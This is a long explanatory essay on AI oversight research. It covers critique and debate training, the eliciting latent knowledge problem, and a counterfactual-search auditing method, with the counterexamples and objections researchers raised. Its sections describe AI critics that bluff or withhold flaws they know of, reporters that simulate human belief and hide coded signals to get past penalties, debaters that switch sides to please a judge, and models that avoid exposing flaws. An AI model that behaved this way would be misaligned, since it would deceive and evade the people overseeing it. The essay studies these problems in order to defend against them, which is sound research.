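Kenton and colleagues conclude from the first result that the critic had a latent ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones. That is plausible, but the training supplied correct labels, so it may also have taught the critic to do so. A sharp improvement in the first few training steps would suggest elicitation, while steady improvement over many steps would suggest that the critic was learning something new.

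They suggest two possible reasons for the second critic's slow progress. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have held too firmly to its first opinion. The task was also harder than the critic's role in debate, because the critic had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones. Another possible explanation fits the results on summaries. A critic can discover that a solution is wrong by solving the problem itself and getting a different number, without finding the error. A judge who trusts the proposer's solution then has little reason to believe the critic.

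### The claim that critique training mostly adds ability

Pfau argues that critique training will tend towards enhancement if developers push it far enough. The judge decides a question, such as whether to trust a paper, and training rewards any argument that changes the verdict. The model can draw such arguments from what it already knows about the paper. As its reasoning improves, it can also construct others, and training will favour these whenever they win more often. Pfau expects the same result from possible fixes, such as different prompts or debate. The critics would use abilities gained in training to argue well about the question, but would pay little attention to the particular input.

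A highly trained critic of the flawed paper might prove a theorem showing that transformers can plan without writing out their reasoning. The theorem would be true and would settle the question, but the critic would not have mentioned the positional encoding. Training would have made the model better at mathematics without getting it to say what it knew about the paper.

How strongly the argument applies depends on the question. The example question is about transformers in general, so a critic can answer it without reading the paper. If the overseer asked whether a program has a bug, the critic would have to discuss the program. Kenton and colleagues' mathematics problems fall in between, because a critic could ignore the proposer's solution and solve the problem from scratch. In practice, their trained critics mostly objected to skipped steps and the wording of problems. But these critics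 stopped improving early in training, so they are weak evidence about the limit Pfau has in mind.

An enhanced critic may also rediscover information the model already had. Finding more flaws by reasoning reduces the number it has to recall. For example, if training makes the critic better at analysing code, it may work out that the planning result depends on the positional encoding, whether or not it had detected this before.

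### Whether a correct verdict is enough

A defender of critique training can accept Pfau's description but deny that it is a problem, because new arguments help a judge as long as they are true. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, people found about 50 per cent more flaws with help from a model's critiques. The benefit didn't depend on whether the model had known about the flaws beforehand. And if the overseer only has to decide whether to trust a paper, any argument that leads to the correct decision is good enough.

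This reply is convincing for many everyday uses, such as deciding whether to accept a piece of code or a proof. But each gain in the critic's ability is also a gain in the ability of the model that developers are trying to oversee. When the same weights serve as both critic and proposer, a model that learns to construct better arguments as a critic can also use them as a proposer.

The reply is also weaker when developers want to know what a model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues are concerned with tests for dangerous capabilities, in which developers fine-tune a model to find out how much harm it could help someone cause. If the fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability the model has, the test makes the model look safer than it is. If the fine-tuning adds an ability, the result overstates what users could get from the original model by prompting.

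The distinction matters most when the model knows about a flaw that better reasoning alone would not reveal. Suppose a plan for a pumping station specifies a common type of bearing. The model has learned from thousands of repair logs in its training data that bearings from one factory tend to fail within a year. Nobody has published this pattern, and nothing in the plan or the manufacturer's specifications implies it. If training only makes the critic a better engineer, it will check the loads, flow rates and costs more expertly and find nothing wrong, so the judge will approve the plan and the pumps will fail.

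Better reasoning might lead the critic to ask for the factory's repair records. But the plan contains hundreds of parts, and without the pattern from the logs the critic has no reason to single out the bearing. Adding an opponent in self-play doesn't solve this, because both players know the same things and neither earns a reward for mentioning the logs until one happens to do so. Here, the judge can reach the correct verdict only if training draws out what the model already knew.

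After the pumps fail, the operator will also want to know whether the model could have warned them. If the model lacked relevant information, more training or better data might prevent the next failure. If it had the information but withheld it, the operator has to re-examine every other plan the model approved, including those where its critiques were true.

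## Inductive bias: which arguments training reaches first

The critic that approved the pumping station had read about the faulty bearings in the repair logs, and a judge who looked up the factory's records would have accepted an objection to the bearings. Whether training ever produces that objection depends on the reward it would earn, what the model happens to write early in training, and which habits it acquires most easily.

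### Three causes of a misleading critic

A critic can become misleading because misleading arguments earn more reward, for example when a bluff convinces the judge more often than a true critique does. A better judge or an opponent that exposes bluffs can fix this.

Training can also fail because of the search. In the flawed paper example, the critic never mentioned the positional encoding, so it was never rewarded for doing so, and a better judge wouldn't have helped.

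Or the reward may favor neither argument. In the example of the program that opens files, both real flaws convinced the judge equally often, although the model had known about only one beforehand. Which flaw the critic learns to raise then depends on its inductive bias, which includes the starting model's tendencies, the network's design and how the training algorithm adjusts the weights.

Experiments could distinguish these causes. If the misleading arguments disappear when an answer key replaces the judge, the reward caused them. Wen and colleagues' models, for example, misled people far less after training on actual correctness. If researchers add the missing critique to the model's samples by hand and training then keeps it, the problem was that the search hadn't found it. If different starting models or random seeds lead to different critics that earn the same reward, the reward didn't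 determine which critic training produced.

Christiano (2021), in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, distinguishes two of these causes in a model that learns to answer questions from human answers. If the human answers contain predictable errors, a model that predicts what people say scores better than an honest one, so the training signal is at fault. Even without errors, inductive bias can favor predicting what people say, because a model that already has to predict people can reuse that ability to answer questions, but may have to learn from scratch how to put its own knowledge into words. The search causes no trouble in his example because people supply the answers, whereas in critique training the model has to come up with the critique itself.

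### The best policy under a penalty

During reinforcement learning, developers often penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting model writes critique *y*, π(*y*) the probability after training, and *r*(*y*) the critique's reward. Training then tries to maximise the average of

*r*(*y*) − *b* ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)),

where *b* is the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one critique to another brings no gain. This expression must therefore have the same value for every critique, which gives

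π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*b*).

The new probability is proportional to the old one multiplied by a factor that grows very quickly with the reward.

Suppose a human-style critique starts with a probability of 0.1 and receives an average reward of 0.6. The model's own insight starts with a probability of 0.000001 and receives a reward of 1.0 because it always wins. The human-style critique is initially 100,000 times as likely, but the insight's extra reward of 0.4 multiplies its relative odds by exp(0.4/*b*). At *b* = 0.1 this factor is about 55, so the human-style critique remains more common by roughly 1,800 to 1. At *b* = 0.03 the factor is about 620,000, and the insight becomes more common by about 6 to 1. The two are equally likely near *b* = 0.035.

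A developer who doesn't know that the insight exists can't calculate this threshold. Weakening the penalty as far as possible isn't a safe alternative, because it helps every rare critique with a high reward, including bluffs. A bluff that starts with a probability of one in a thousand and always fools the judge earns the same reward as the insight. When two critiques earn equal rewards, the formula preserves the ratio of their starting probabilities, so the bluff stays 1,000 times as likely as the insight whatever the value of *b*.

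### Why training may never get there

The formula describes the best policy among all possible ones, but training can only compare critiques that the model samples. In 500 critiques from the starting model, the human-style one appears about 50 times, while the insight has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of appearing at all. The model would have to write about 690,000 critiques to have an even chance of producing the insight. With eight votes on each, as in Google DeepMind's experiment, the judge would have to vote more than five million times.

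In a simplified model of training, the algorithm adjusts a separate score for each critique, and the average push on a score is proportional to the critique's current probability multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If the average reward is 0.2, the push is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for the human-style critique and 0.000001 × 0.8 = 0.0000008 for the insight, a ratio of 50,000 to 1. Early success with the human-style critique also makes the insight harder to find. If the human-style critique's probability rises to 0.9 and the other critiques shrink in proportion, the insight's probability falls to about one in nine million.

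What a model learns on other problems can make it more or less likely to write the insight before it has ever written it, because real networks don't keep a separate score for each critique.

Changing the starting point with a better prompt may achieve more than adjusting the penalty, though someone still has to think of that prompt. If it raises the insight's starting probability to one in a thousand, 500 samples have about a 39 per cent chance of containing the insight. The formula's threshold also rises to about *b* = 0.087, so the insight can win under a much stronger penalty.

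### Why simplicity might favour either reporter

In the diamond problem, the human simulator answers what a person would believe, and the direct translator reports what the predictor represents. Both earn the same reward on every question that people can check correctly. If training favours simpler solutions, it is more likely to produce whichever of the two takes less information to specify. Christiano and colleagues mention weight decay, which keeps weights small, and stopping training early as methods that might favour simpler solutions.

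There is a good argument that the translator is simpler. A human simulator needs a complete model of how people understand the world, including how their concepts relate to one another, whereas a translator needs only a rule for finding each concept in the predictor. Developers could increase this advantage by training a reporter to answer a single question, such as where the diamonds are. The translator would then need rules for only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need its complete model of human understanding.

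But the translator's rules can get longer as the predictor grows. To report how many people are in a room, the translator might have to translate from solid bodies, then from molecules, then from atoms, and finally from physical fields. Each layer adds to the rules, while the human model stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is unrealistic, but think it plausible that translation is already complex for existing networks.

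This comparison assumes that the simulator has to supply its own model of people. Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, considers a network whose world model already includes people. The simulator can then treat a question as just a string of characters and look up what a person would reply. The translator has to understand the question, but it may be able to reuse part of the network's model of people, which includes information about how they use language. Hubinger thinks this reuse could plausibly remove the simulator's advantage.

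It would not do so if the network modelled people as collections of neurons, because the meanings of words would be hard to work out from the neurons. Nor would it work if the network's account of human language included people's mistakes and the translator copied them. Language models learn by predicting human writing, so Hubinger's assumption fits them better than a vault that supplies no model of people. For them, the difficulty of building a human model probably does little to prevent simulation.

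### Why speed might favour honesty

A penalty on computation could favour the translator even where a penalty on complexity doesn't. The simulator has to run inference on the human model to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. This advantage may grow as the predictor becomes more capable and does more of the computation.

However, the translator saves little if the training questions are easy for the simulator. If the predictor has trillions of parts, finding the relevant ones could take longer than working out what a person would think. Harder questions help only if the translator can answer them. Both reporters could fail on an encrypted message, for instance.

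Christiano and colleagues find this approach more hopeful than a penalty on complexity, because a cleverly chosen set of questions might give the translator a large enough advantage. They leave open how to design such a set. A very strong speed penalty could favour a reporter that memorises the training answers, which may be the fastest option but fails on every new question. Developers would have to combine the penalty with some preference for simplicity, which could bring back the simulator's advantage.

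### Penalties on human simulation

Researchers have proposed many other ways to make training prefer the translator. The Alignment Research Center ran a contest for such proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The prize-winning proposals survived the counterexamples published by then, and the organisation went on to describe new counterexamples. The table covers several families of proposals from the contest and from Christiano and colleagues' original report.

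| Proposal | Why it might favour translation | How a human simulator could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | A simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same | It uses the internal state as a random seed to pick a story that fits the video |
| Penalise reporters that read many parts of the predictor | A translator may need only the parts about the diamond | Sometimes fewer parts reveal what a person will believe than what is true |
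| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | Compression can remove the details needed to predict a person's belief | The shortest summary may itself describe what a person would believe |
| Penalise reporters that also work with other predictors | A translator depends on the details of one predictor | It checks for the expected predictor and gives nonsense answers for any other |
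| Penalise reporters that help another model predict people | A simulator contains a model of people | It stores that model in a scrambled form that the other model can't use |
| Require similar answers for similar internal states | A simulator's answer flips when a theft becomes just too quick to see | A small internal change, such as adding "not" to a sentence, can represent a large change in the world, so honest answers may jump too |

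One proposal is for developers to penalise reporters that rely on results from late in the predictor's calculation. Suppose a robber takes the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen later rips in view of the camera. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has calculated that it happens, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has calculated whether the screen will rip.

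Christiano and colleagues respond with the example of a more careful robber, who first makes the camera permanently show the diamond and will steal it only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe without first computing whether the robber steals it. A reporter that stops there answers sooner than an honest one and reports that the diamond is safe.

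Other proposals reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI model with a task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would no longer work, because the second model couldn't use them. But the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. If developers required answers to be short and consistent with each other, the reporter could put the code in its answers about things the video leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers could exclude irrelevant questions like that one, but the video also leaves open whether someone has tampered with the camera.

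Some contestants suggested finding the smallest change inside the predictor that makes the reporter say the diamond is gone. Developers would then rerun the rest of the predictor's calculation and ask people whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. If the reporter is a translator, the change should alter the predictor's representation of the diamond, and the rerun should produce the other consequences of its being gone. A simulator could instead check one unimportant part of the predictor for signs of tampering. If it found any, it would read the altered values as a coded instruction to describe a world without the diamond, and its answers would pass the test.

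Developers might also be able to start with a predictor simple enough that translation is the easiest way to answer. They would then make the predictor more capable in small steps and update the reporter each time, hoping that small updates preserve its honesty. Machine learning researchers commonly have a similar hope that a model made honest early in training will stay honest. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that gradually introduces a completely new way of predicting. Even if the new method contributes little to its predictions at first, the reporter needs entirely new rules to translate it, and simulating a person may be easier than learning them. The reporter could then translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate people for the rest.

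Other proposals in the contest would train a model on labels from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, mark each label with its source, and then ask the model how an evaluator better than any in the series would answer. Harris and colleagues' later experiments with described evaluators follow a similar plan. The Alignment Research Center objects that the model would probably learn how the actual labels were produced, and could behave badly when asked about an evaluator who never produced any.

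All these counterexamples describe reporters that could exist, but nobody has found one in a trained network. Most of them also assume that simulation is so much easier than translation that training would favor the simulator even if it needed extra machinery. If the difference is small, a penalty that makes the simulator's task somewhat harder could be enough to make training favor the translator. Christiano and colleagues say that their penalties at least reduce the range of situations in which training would prefer a simulator.

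Debate training as described so far doesn't include such penalties. The nearest equivalent is a check for consistency across cases, where a critic could point out that the proposer reports tampering in one scene but not in an almost identical one where the tampering is harder to see. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a reporter could learn to pass any consistency check people can apply. They don't consider their argument conclusive, and finding consistent lies might take more computation than telling the truth.

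### Making translation pay for itself

Christiano also proposed a change to training that would cancel the simulator's advantage in simplicity. In an invented example, suppose each extra bit of description halves a solution's starting probability, and the world model takes *W* bits, of which 500 describe how people use language. Looking up what a person would say adds 50 bits to the world model, while translating honestly adds 500. Ordinary training for simplicity then favors simulation by 450 bits.

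Christiano's procedure includes both ways of answering in one network:

1. It specifies the simulator, the translator and a world model with a gap where the model of people should be. The two ways of answering take 550 bits together.
2. It fills the gap with randomly chosen models of people until the simulator and the translator agree on the training questions.
3. Agreement on enough questions determines how the people in the model use language, so the description no longer needs 500 bits for that.

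The total is *W* + 550 − 500 = *W* + 50 bits, the same as for simulation alone, so translation has no advantage yet. Christiano hopes to give it one with a more careful labelling process that catches some of people's mistakes. A model that copies people's ordinary answers would then no longer fit the data.

Hubinger, who worked on the problem with Christiano, found several ways for a network to cheat. The rule that two outputs must agree is a powerful filter, but the network doesn't have to use it for honesty. It could instead use the rule to make its world model predict one half of each training input from the other half. This would save many bits in describing the world, but the network would still simulate people.

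Hubinger's revised version applies the check to all possible inputs instead of the training data, but only where a person should be able to understand the question. The network can then fill the gap with people who understand nothing, so the check never applies. Hubinger calls this problem "rocks for brains" and considers it basically fatal to this version. The network could also fill the gap with people who never get into situations that are hard to model, such as living for a million years.

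Developers might fix this by applying the check only to basic facts about the world, if they can define those facts without referring to a model of people. Hubinger doesn't think this would be especially hard, but he leaves other problems unsolved. His analysis also concerns an idealised preference for simplicity, and he postpones the question of how to turn it into a training method.

Even a working version might produce false answers. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a follow-up from 2021, Christiano describes an idealised human who draws the best possible conclusions from the available observations and then answers. He suggests that methods like his could teach a model to give this person's answers. These answers would contain no careless mistakes, but if the camera shows a perfect fake, the best conclusion from the video may still be that the diamond is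 safe.

### Whether models argue better for what they believe

Training would start from a better position if models were naturally better at arguing for what they believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), a year before their study of debates without a hidden document. They asked four models 300 opinion questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked each question five times and took each model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which at least one model changed its view, which left 145.

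The models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, then debated each other on both sides of every question before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they argued for their own beliefs, in both debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

However, a separate comparison of the arguments gave the opposite result. GPT-5-chat read unlabeled pairs of arguments by the same model, one for the model's belief and one against it, and consistently rated the arguments against it as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and may produce more elaborate arguments, as it sometimes does in people, but they doubt how far the analogy extends to AI.

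The judge's own opinions may be a better explanation. The judge ruled on each question 24 times, with different debaters and argument orders, and chose the same side 84.5 per cent of the time on average. Carro and colleagues infer that its prior beliefs played a substantial role. If the judge shares many opinions with the debaters, a model that argues for its own belief is usually also arguing for the judge's and can win with the weaker argument. A fairer test would compare two models that argue for the same side of the same question when only one of them believes it. Every model argued both sides, so the existing debates may already contain such cases.

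The models' choice of side is less encouraging. In another part of the study, Carro and colleagues described a judge whose character conflicted with a model's belief and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models frequently switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but rarely departed from their beliefs when no judge was described. The questions had no correct answers, so this doesn't show that the models would abandon a known fact to please a judge, but it suggests that telling judges what they already believe is a common habit before debate training begins. Training could then strengthen that habit from the first batch wherever it wins verdicts, without first having to discover it through a one-in-a-million sample.

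## Searching for altered inputs instead of asking for critiques

To find a flaw that no reviewer would mention, a developer can use a method that doesn't rely on critiques. *Auditing LMs with counterfactual search*, which Pfau posted on 20 February 2024, proposes searching for an altered version of the input that changes the model's own verdict. A person or a trusted model then compares the two versions. In a comment under the post, Pfau describes the method as a correction to an inductive bias. The search favours alterations that both change the verdict and are ones the model itself treats as closely related to the original.

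The method could also bring out knowledge that a model has but doesn't state. For example, a model might choose a better positional encoding when it rewrites the code, even if it never writes that the result depends on the encoding.

### The objective

Let *x* be the input, *y* the model's verdict on it, *x*′ an altered input and *y*′ the opposite verdict. The search looks for the *x*′ that maximises

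log P(*y*′|*x*′) + log P(*x*′|*x*) − log P(*x*′),

where P is the probability that a language model assigns to a text.

The first term is high when the model is likely to give the opposite verdict on the altered input. The second is high when a model that has just read the original can easily predict the altered input. The third subtracts how predictable the altered input is without the original.

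For example, suppose one alteration has a log-probability of −20 after the original and −60 on its own. The last two terms give −20 + 60 = 40, so reading the original made this text e⁴⁰ times as likely, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ times. Another alteration has log-probabilities of −55 and −60, which give 5, so the original made it only about 150 times as likely. The two texts are equally improbable on their own, but the first is much more closely related to the original. A stock sentence with log-probabilities of −15 and −16 scores only 1, but without the third term it would score highest, because it is more probable after the original than either alteration.

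By this measure, a Spanish translation is close to the English original even though nearly every word changes, because after the first few words the model can predict the rest from the English. The measure can also reflect patterns that the model has learned but no person has noticed. Pfau imagines a faulty random number generator whose simulated coin flips alternate slightly too often. For a model trained on many of its printouts, an altered string of flips would count as closer to the original if it fit this pattern. But the original has to supply some of the evidence for the pattern, because a pattern visible in the altered text alone raises the second and third terms equally.

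The plain sum has a weakness because it gives an exact copy of the original a high score. If the original has a log-probability of −60 on its own and −1 when the model only has to copy it, the copy scores 59 on the last two terms. If the model gives the opposite verdict on the copy one time in a thousand, the first term subtracts 6.9. The total is still about 52, while the closely related alteration can't exceed 40. The search therefore needs a heavier weight on the verdict, or a rule that excludes alterations that leave the verdict unchanged. Pfau mentions a restriction of this kind but leaves it out of the formula.

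A developer could make the search efficient by selecting alterations with best-of-N sampling and training a second model to propose similar ones directly. The post suggests using this second model's alterations either as part of the reward that trains the main model or only to check a main model whose weights stay fixed.

### The flawed paper and its altered code

In the case of the flawed paper, the model calls the paper trustworthy. The alteration to look for is the same paper with a better positional encoding in its code. The developer asks the same question about both versions, namely whether to expect future transformers to fail at planning with filler tokens. The model has two options:

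- It can call the altered paper untrustworthy. The question concerns transformers in general, so changing the encoding should not change the answer unless the model thinks that the encoding matters. It has then revealed that it knew of a fatal objection to the original.
- It can call the altered paper trustworthy too. The developer then runs the altered code and sees the small transformer learn the task that the paper says it can't learn.

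A weaker model that the developer trusts reads both versions of the input and both answers, then decides whether to believe the original verdict, so the untrusted model never has to name the flaw.

The objective makes the first outcome easier to find than the second. A human simulator may well approve both versions, in which case the first term gives the right alteration almost no credit. The trusted model's reaction after the code runs would then have to guide the search. Pfau expects the reward will probably have to include this reaction. He also suggests in a footnote that two models could use the alterations as evidence in a debate.

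Basing the reward on the auditor's reaction brings back the problem of persuasion. For example, an alteration could leak the planning task's answers into the transformer's input. The altered code would then succeed because of the leak, and a careless auditor might reject a sound paper. Still, an auditor can list the changed lines and test each one separately, which is often impossible with the claims in a free-text argument.

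The method can also show that a verdict rests on a bad reason. If a model approves a program mainly because C++ programmers tend to be reliable, translating the program into Python without changing its logic may change the verdict. In another of the post's examples, the administrators' passwords in a database were chosen to produce the same stored code as common passwords such as "password". Changing passwords at random would almost never expose this, but a search guided by the model's knowledge might.

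### The assumption about in-context learning

The method relies on in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights. It needs this ability because a meaningful alteration often changes many parts of the input at once, and the model has to recognise that the changes belong together.

Pfau calls the assumption the "ICL Elicitation Hypothesis". A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts each token. Even a perfect predictor would have part of this loss, H, and the rest, ε, is the model's own shortfall. The hypothesis is roughly that after a simple change to the text, the model's loss will settle at H plus some other shortfall as the text gets longer. The method requires this second shortfall to be small.

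In the earlier example, the altered paper had a log-probability of −20 after the original paper and −60 without it. Suppose the new encoding's first appearance contributes −12 to the first figure and −7 to the second. It is less likely after the original because the model predicts the old encoding again, so the change itself lowers the score by 5. The rest of the altered paper is much more likely after the original, at −8 compared with −53, because most of it repeats the original or follows from the new encoding. This adds 45, so the total is still 40.

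An irrelevant change to one line could earn nearly the same 45 points by leaving the rest of the paper alone. In such cases the last two terms do little to identify the right line, so the search has to rely on the change of verdict. The post acknowledges that direct search can handle single changes with little compute. The last two terms should matter more when a change has consequences throughout the text, since a model that has learned the mechanism can predict those consequences, while one that hasn't will assign each a low probability.

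Pfau admits that the hypothesis depends heavily on what counts as a "simple" change. Pfau's evidence is that larger models make better use of examples in a prompt. One proposed test uses minified JavaScript, which is code that a program has compressed, partly by deleting comments. A model will rarely have seen minified code with comments, so researchers could show it some and measure how quickly it adapts. Even if the hypothesis holds for typical texts, Pfau doesn't expect it to hold for a model whose training data someone has deliberately poisoned.

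### Why a base model does the scoring

Pfau wants the probabilities to come from a base model, which has only learned to predict text and has had no reinforcement learning, so that the method draws out existing knowledge and doesn't reward new ability. Once the base model has been given the flawed paper, a corrected version of the paper's own code becomes far more predictable, while the general theorem a highly trained critic might prove becomes only somewhat more predictable.

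A fixed scorer limits which alterations earn a high score, but the search model can still become a better programmer as it trains. It gains more from this skill when its reward gives more weight to the auditor's reaction. A base model also can't recognise an alteration that depends on something the main model learned later, during reinforcement learning. Pfau concedes that relying on in-context learning will probably stop working for models with a great deal of reinforcement learning, and thinks it sensible to start with ordinary language models.

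Scoring with a base model can also introduce human simulation into the verdict term, even though the other two terms are meant to avoid it. A base model continues a text the way similar texts continue, so its verdict on a paper may be the one a typical reviewer would write.

### A small test on writing style

The post reports one quick experiment in which a model was asked who wrote a passage about the risks of training powerful AI with human feedback. The passage was by Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and the altered version was a rewrite in the style of Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk. Authorship is a reasonable stand-in for latent knowledge because language models recognise authors far better than people do but can't easily explain how.

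GPT-4 produced 25 rewrites from a prompt that included examples of Yudkowsky's writing, and the 13-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 scored them. Pfau compared the rewrite most likely to pass as Yudkowsky's with another that did well on the full objective. The scoring model attributed the first to Yudkowsky with near certainty and the second with 99 per cent probability.

The first rewrite was over 50 per cent longer than the original and strayed further from it than the second did, which the closeness terms should penalise. Its tone was also more self-important. The second called a future AI "a being of such caliber", which Pfau thought might subtly echo Yudkowsky's views on how suddenly AI could become powerful. Both contained signs of incompetence or awkward prose, such as the meaningless phrase "show-point guess" in the first.

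Pfau, who had not read much Yudkowsky, got some concrete new ideas about his style from the experiment. Pfau says it worked in that sense but doesn't consider it particularly strong evidence for the method. That seems right, because the kind of alteration was fixed in advance, so the search never had to find which feature mattered, and there was no answer key for what makes a passage sound like Yudkowsky. GPT-4 had also been through RLHF, which may have distorted the range of rewrites.

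As a next step, the post proposes a better test that uses cases where researchers already know a model's verdict depends on some subtle feature. They could then check whether alterations to that feature score as closer to the original than uninteresting alterations do.

### Whether the score finds the right alterations

Fabien Roger, a co-author of the study of password-locked models, raised several objections in the comments. He argued that the best fix for a flawed experiment will often be one that no person would have written when revising it. A model trained on human text would then give that fix a tiny probability, so the search would miss the knowledge it was designed to find.

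Pfau replied that an alteration can score well even when its opening is very improbable, as long as the model can predict what follows. The new encoding, for example, lost 5 points and gained 45. This answer is good for changes with many predictable consequences, but weaker for a fix based on physics or mathematics beyond the base model's abilities, because the model would assign a low probability to each consequence too.

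Roger also worried that the score might reward gibberish. Suppose the next word is obviously "the", and the model gives "avocado" a log-probability of −10 whether or not it has read the original. The second term lowers the score by 10 and the third raises it by 10, so writing "avocado" doesn't lower the score. The subtraction that keeps improbable but useful changes from losing too many points also removes the penalty for improbable nonsense.

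In reply, Pfau explained that the experiment had in effect multiplied log P(*x*′) by a small weight *c*. With *c* = 0.1, "avocado" costs 9 points. But a small weight also restores some of the advantage of stock phrases, as the earlier examples show:

| Altered text | Log-probability after the original | Log-probability alone | Score, *c* = 1 | Score, *c* = 0.5 | Score, *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
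| Closely related | −20 | −60 | 40 | 10 | −14 |
| Loosely related | −55 | −60 | 5 | −25 | −49 |
| Stock sentence | −15 | −16 | 1 | −7 | −13.4 |

At *c* = 0.1, the stock sentence scores slightly higher than the closely related alteration. A weight of 0.5 ranks the closely related text first and still subtracts 5 points for "avocado", so a suitable compromise may exist, but the right weight will depend on the texts. The verdict term and the auditor's check should also remove some of the nonsense.

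Fluent alterations can be useless too. Replacing a safe software component with one that has known security holes would change the verdict on a program, but the auditor would learn nothing about the original program. Pfau suggests either rewarding alterations that the auditor finds interesting or subtracting the score that a less capable model would give, and thinks the first is more likely to work.

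The post itself raises a harder case, in which relevant changes come bundled with irrelevant ones. When a model generates a version of the paper with a better positional encoding, it may be producing a later version of the paper, which would also replace outdated software calls and adopt other improvements. This set of changes could be far more probable than the encoding change alone, and the auditor might not be able to tell which change matters. One of the other changes could even cancel the effect of the encoding. Pfau hopes that comparing many alterations would reveal the pattern. If the verdict changes in 45 of 50 versions with the new encoding and in 5 of 50 without it, the encoding is probably responsible. This method fails if the new encoding always appears with the same other changes, and a main model trained against the auditor could learn to exploit the confusion.

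### Whether the search is easier

A high score for the right alteration helps only once the search generates that alteration. A change with a log-probability of −12 appears about once in 160,000 samples. Roger therefore asked whether the method explores any better than ordinary reinforcement learning, since each altered input yields only one verdict.

Pfau agreed that the usual exploration problems probably remain but pointed out that the closeness terms give feedback on every token, whereas a critic normally gets feedback only on whether its whole critique worked. Roger answered that penalties for moving away from a starting model also do this, and Pfau conceded the point. Such feedback keeps the text close to the original but doesn't help the search find which change will alter the verdict.

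The remaining argument for easier exploration is that a search model can generalise. If it has learned from thousands of programs to replace outdated design choices, it may try a new encoding without first finding one by luck. Pfau expects generalisation to help, but says it is unclear how well this will work and that testing it should be a priority.

The models might also deliberately avoid exploring. Roger noted that the verdict model and the search model, which proposes alterations, could both avoid revealing a flaw that people will never discover, though he added that other oversight methods have the same weakness. Pfau was less concerned about this when the verdict model stays fixed and only the search model learns.

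By the end of the exchange, Roger thought the valuable idea was using altered inputs to expose contradictions, which developers could then use to correct the model's verdicts. He thought the particular score mattered less. He wasn't sure this would work beyond cases like the flawed paper, where a small change reveals the error, and he asked for a follow-up with full training details and a toy demonstration. Pfau planned to look into the training details. None of the titles in Pfau's list of forum posts up to June 2026 suggests such a follow-up, and no test of the objective by other researchers has been found.

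### Related work with altered inputs

Researchers were searching over inputs to audit models before 2024. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) searched for inputs that lead to a chosen kind of output. One example is a harmless opening that a model continues with abuse. They found the search difficult because suitable inputs are rare and text can't change by tiny degrees. Starting from a particular input and staying close to it narrows the search, but the text is still discrete.

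Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, work in the opposite direction. They change a model's internal representation, for example of a person's gender, and convert the result into altered text. This shows what the change means in words, but someone has to choose which representation to change, which is hard when the model's concepts are unfamiliar. Pfau's search tries to avoid that choice.

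The most similar recent work is *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which uses altered prompts to find out what causes a model's behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a run of this procedure on real user prompts. One AI model looks for a non-obvious behaviour in ten responses to a prompt and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it. An AI agent then edits the prompt to test possible causes and collects ten new responses to each edited version. If the behaviour appears in nine responses before an edit and two afterwards, whatever the edit changed probably affects the behaviour.

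Anthropic's account of this research also compares altered inputs with tools that read a model's activations. AI agents had to predict whether a proposed edit would change the model's behaviour. Agents given any of three such tools did no better than an agent that saw only the transcript, although each tool had helped in earlier tests on specially trained models. Running the altered prompt can therefore provide information that current activation-reading tools do not.

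These experiments don't test Pfau's objective. An agent chooses the edits by forming hypotheses, so it may overlook causes it can't describe, and the experiments cover behaviour in general rather than false verdicts. But researchers could use the data for the test that the 2024 post proposed. The introspective-oversight study kept 1,753 edits that changed a behaviour's frequency by either at least 50 percentage points or at most 10. Researchers could score both groups with a base model and check whether it rates the edits with large effects as closer to the original prompt.
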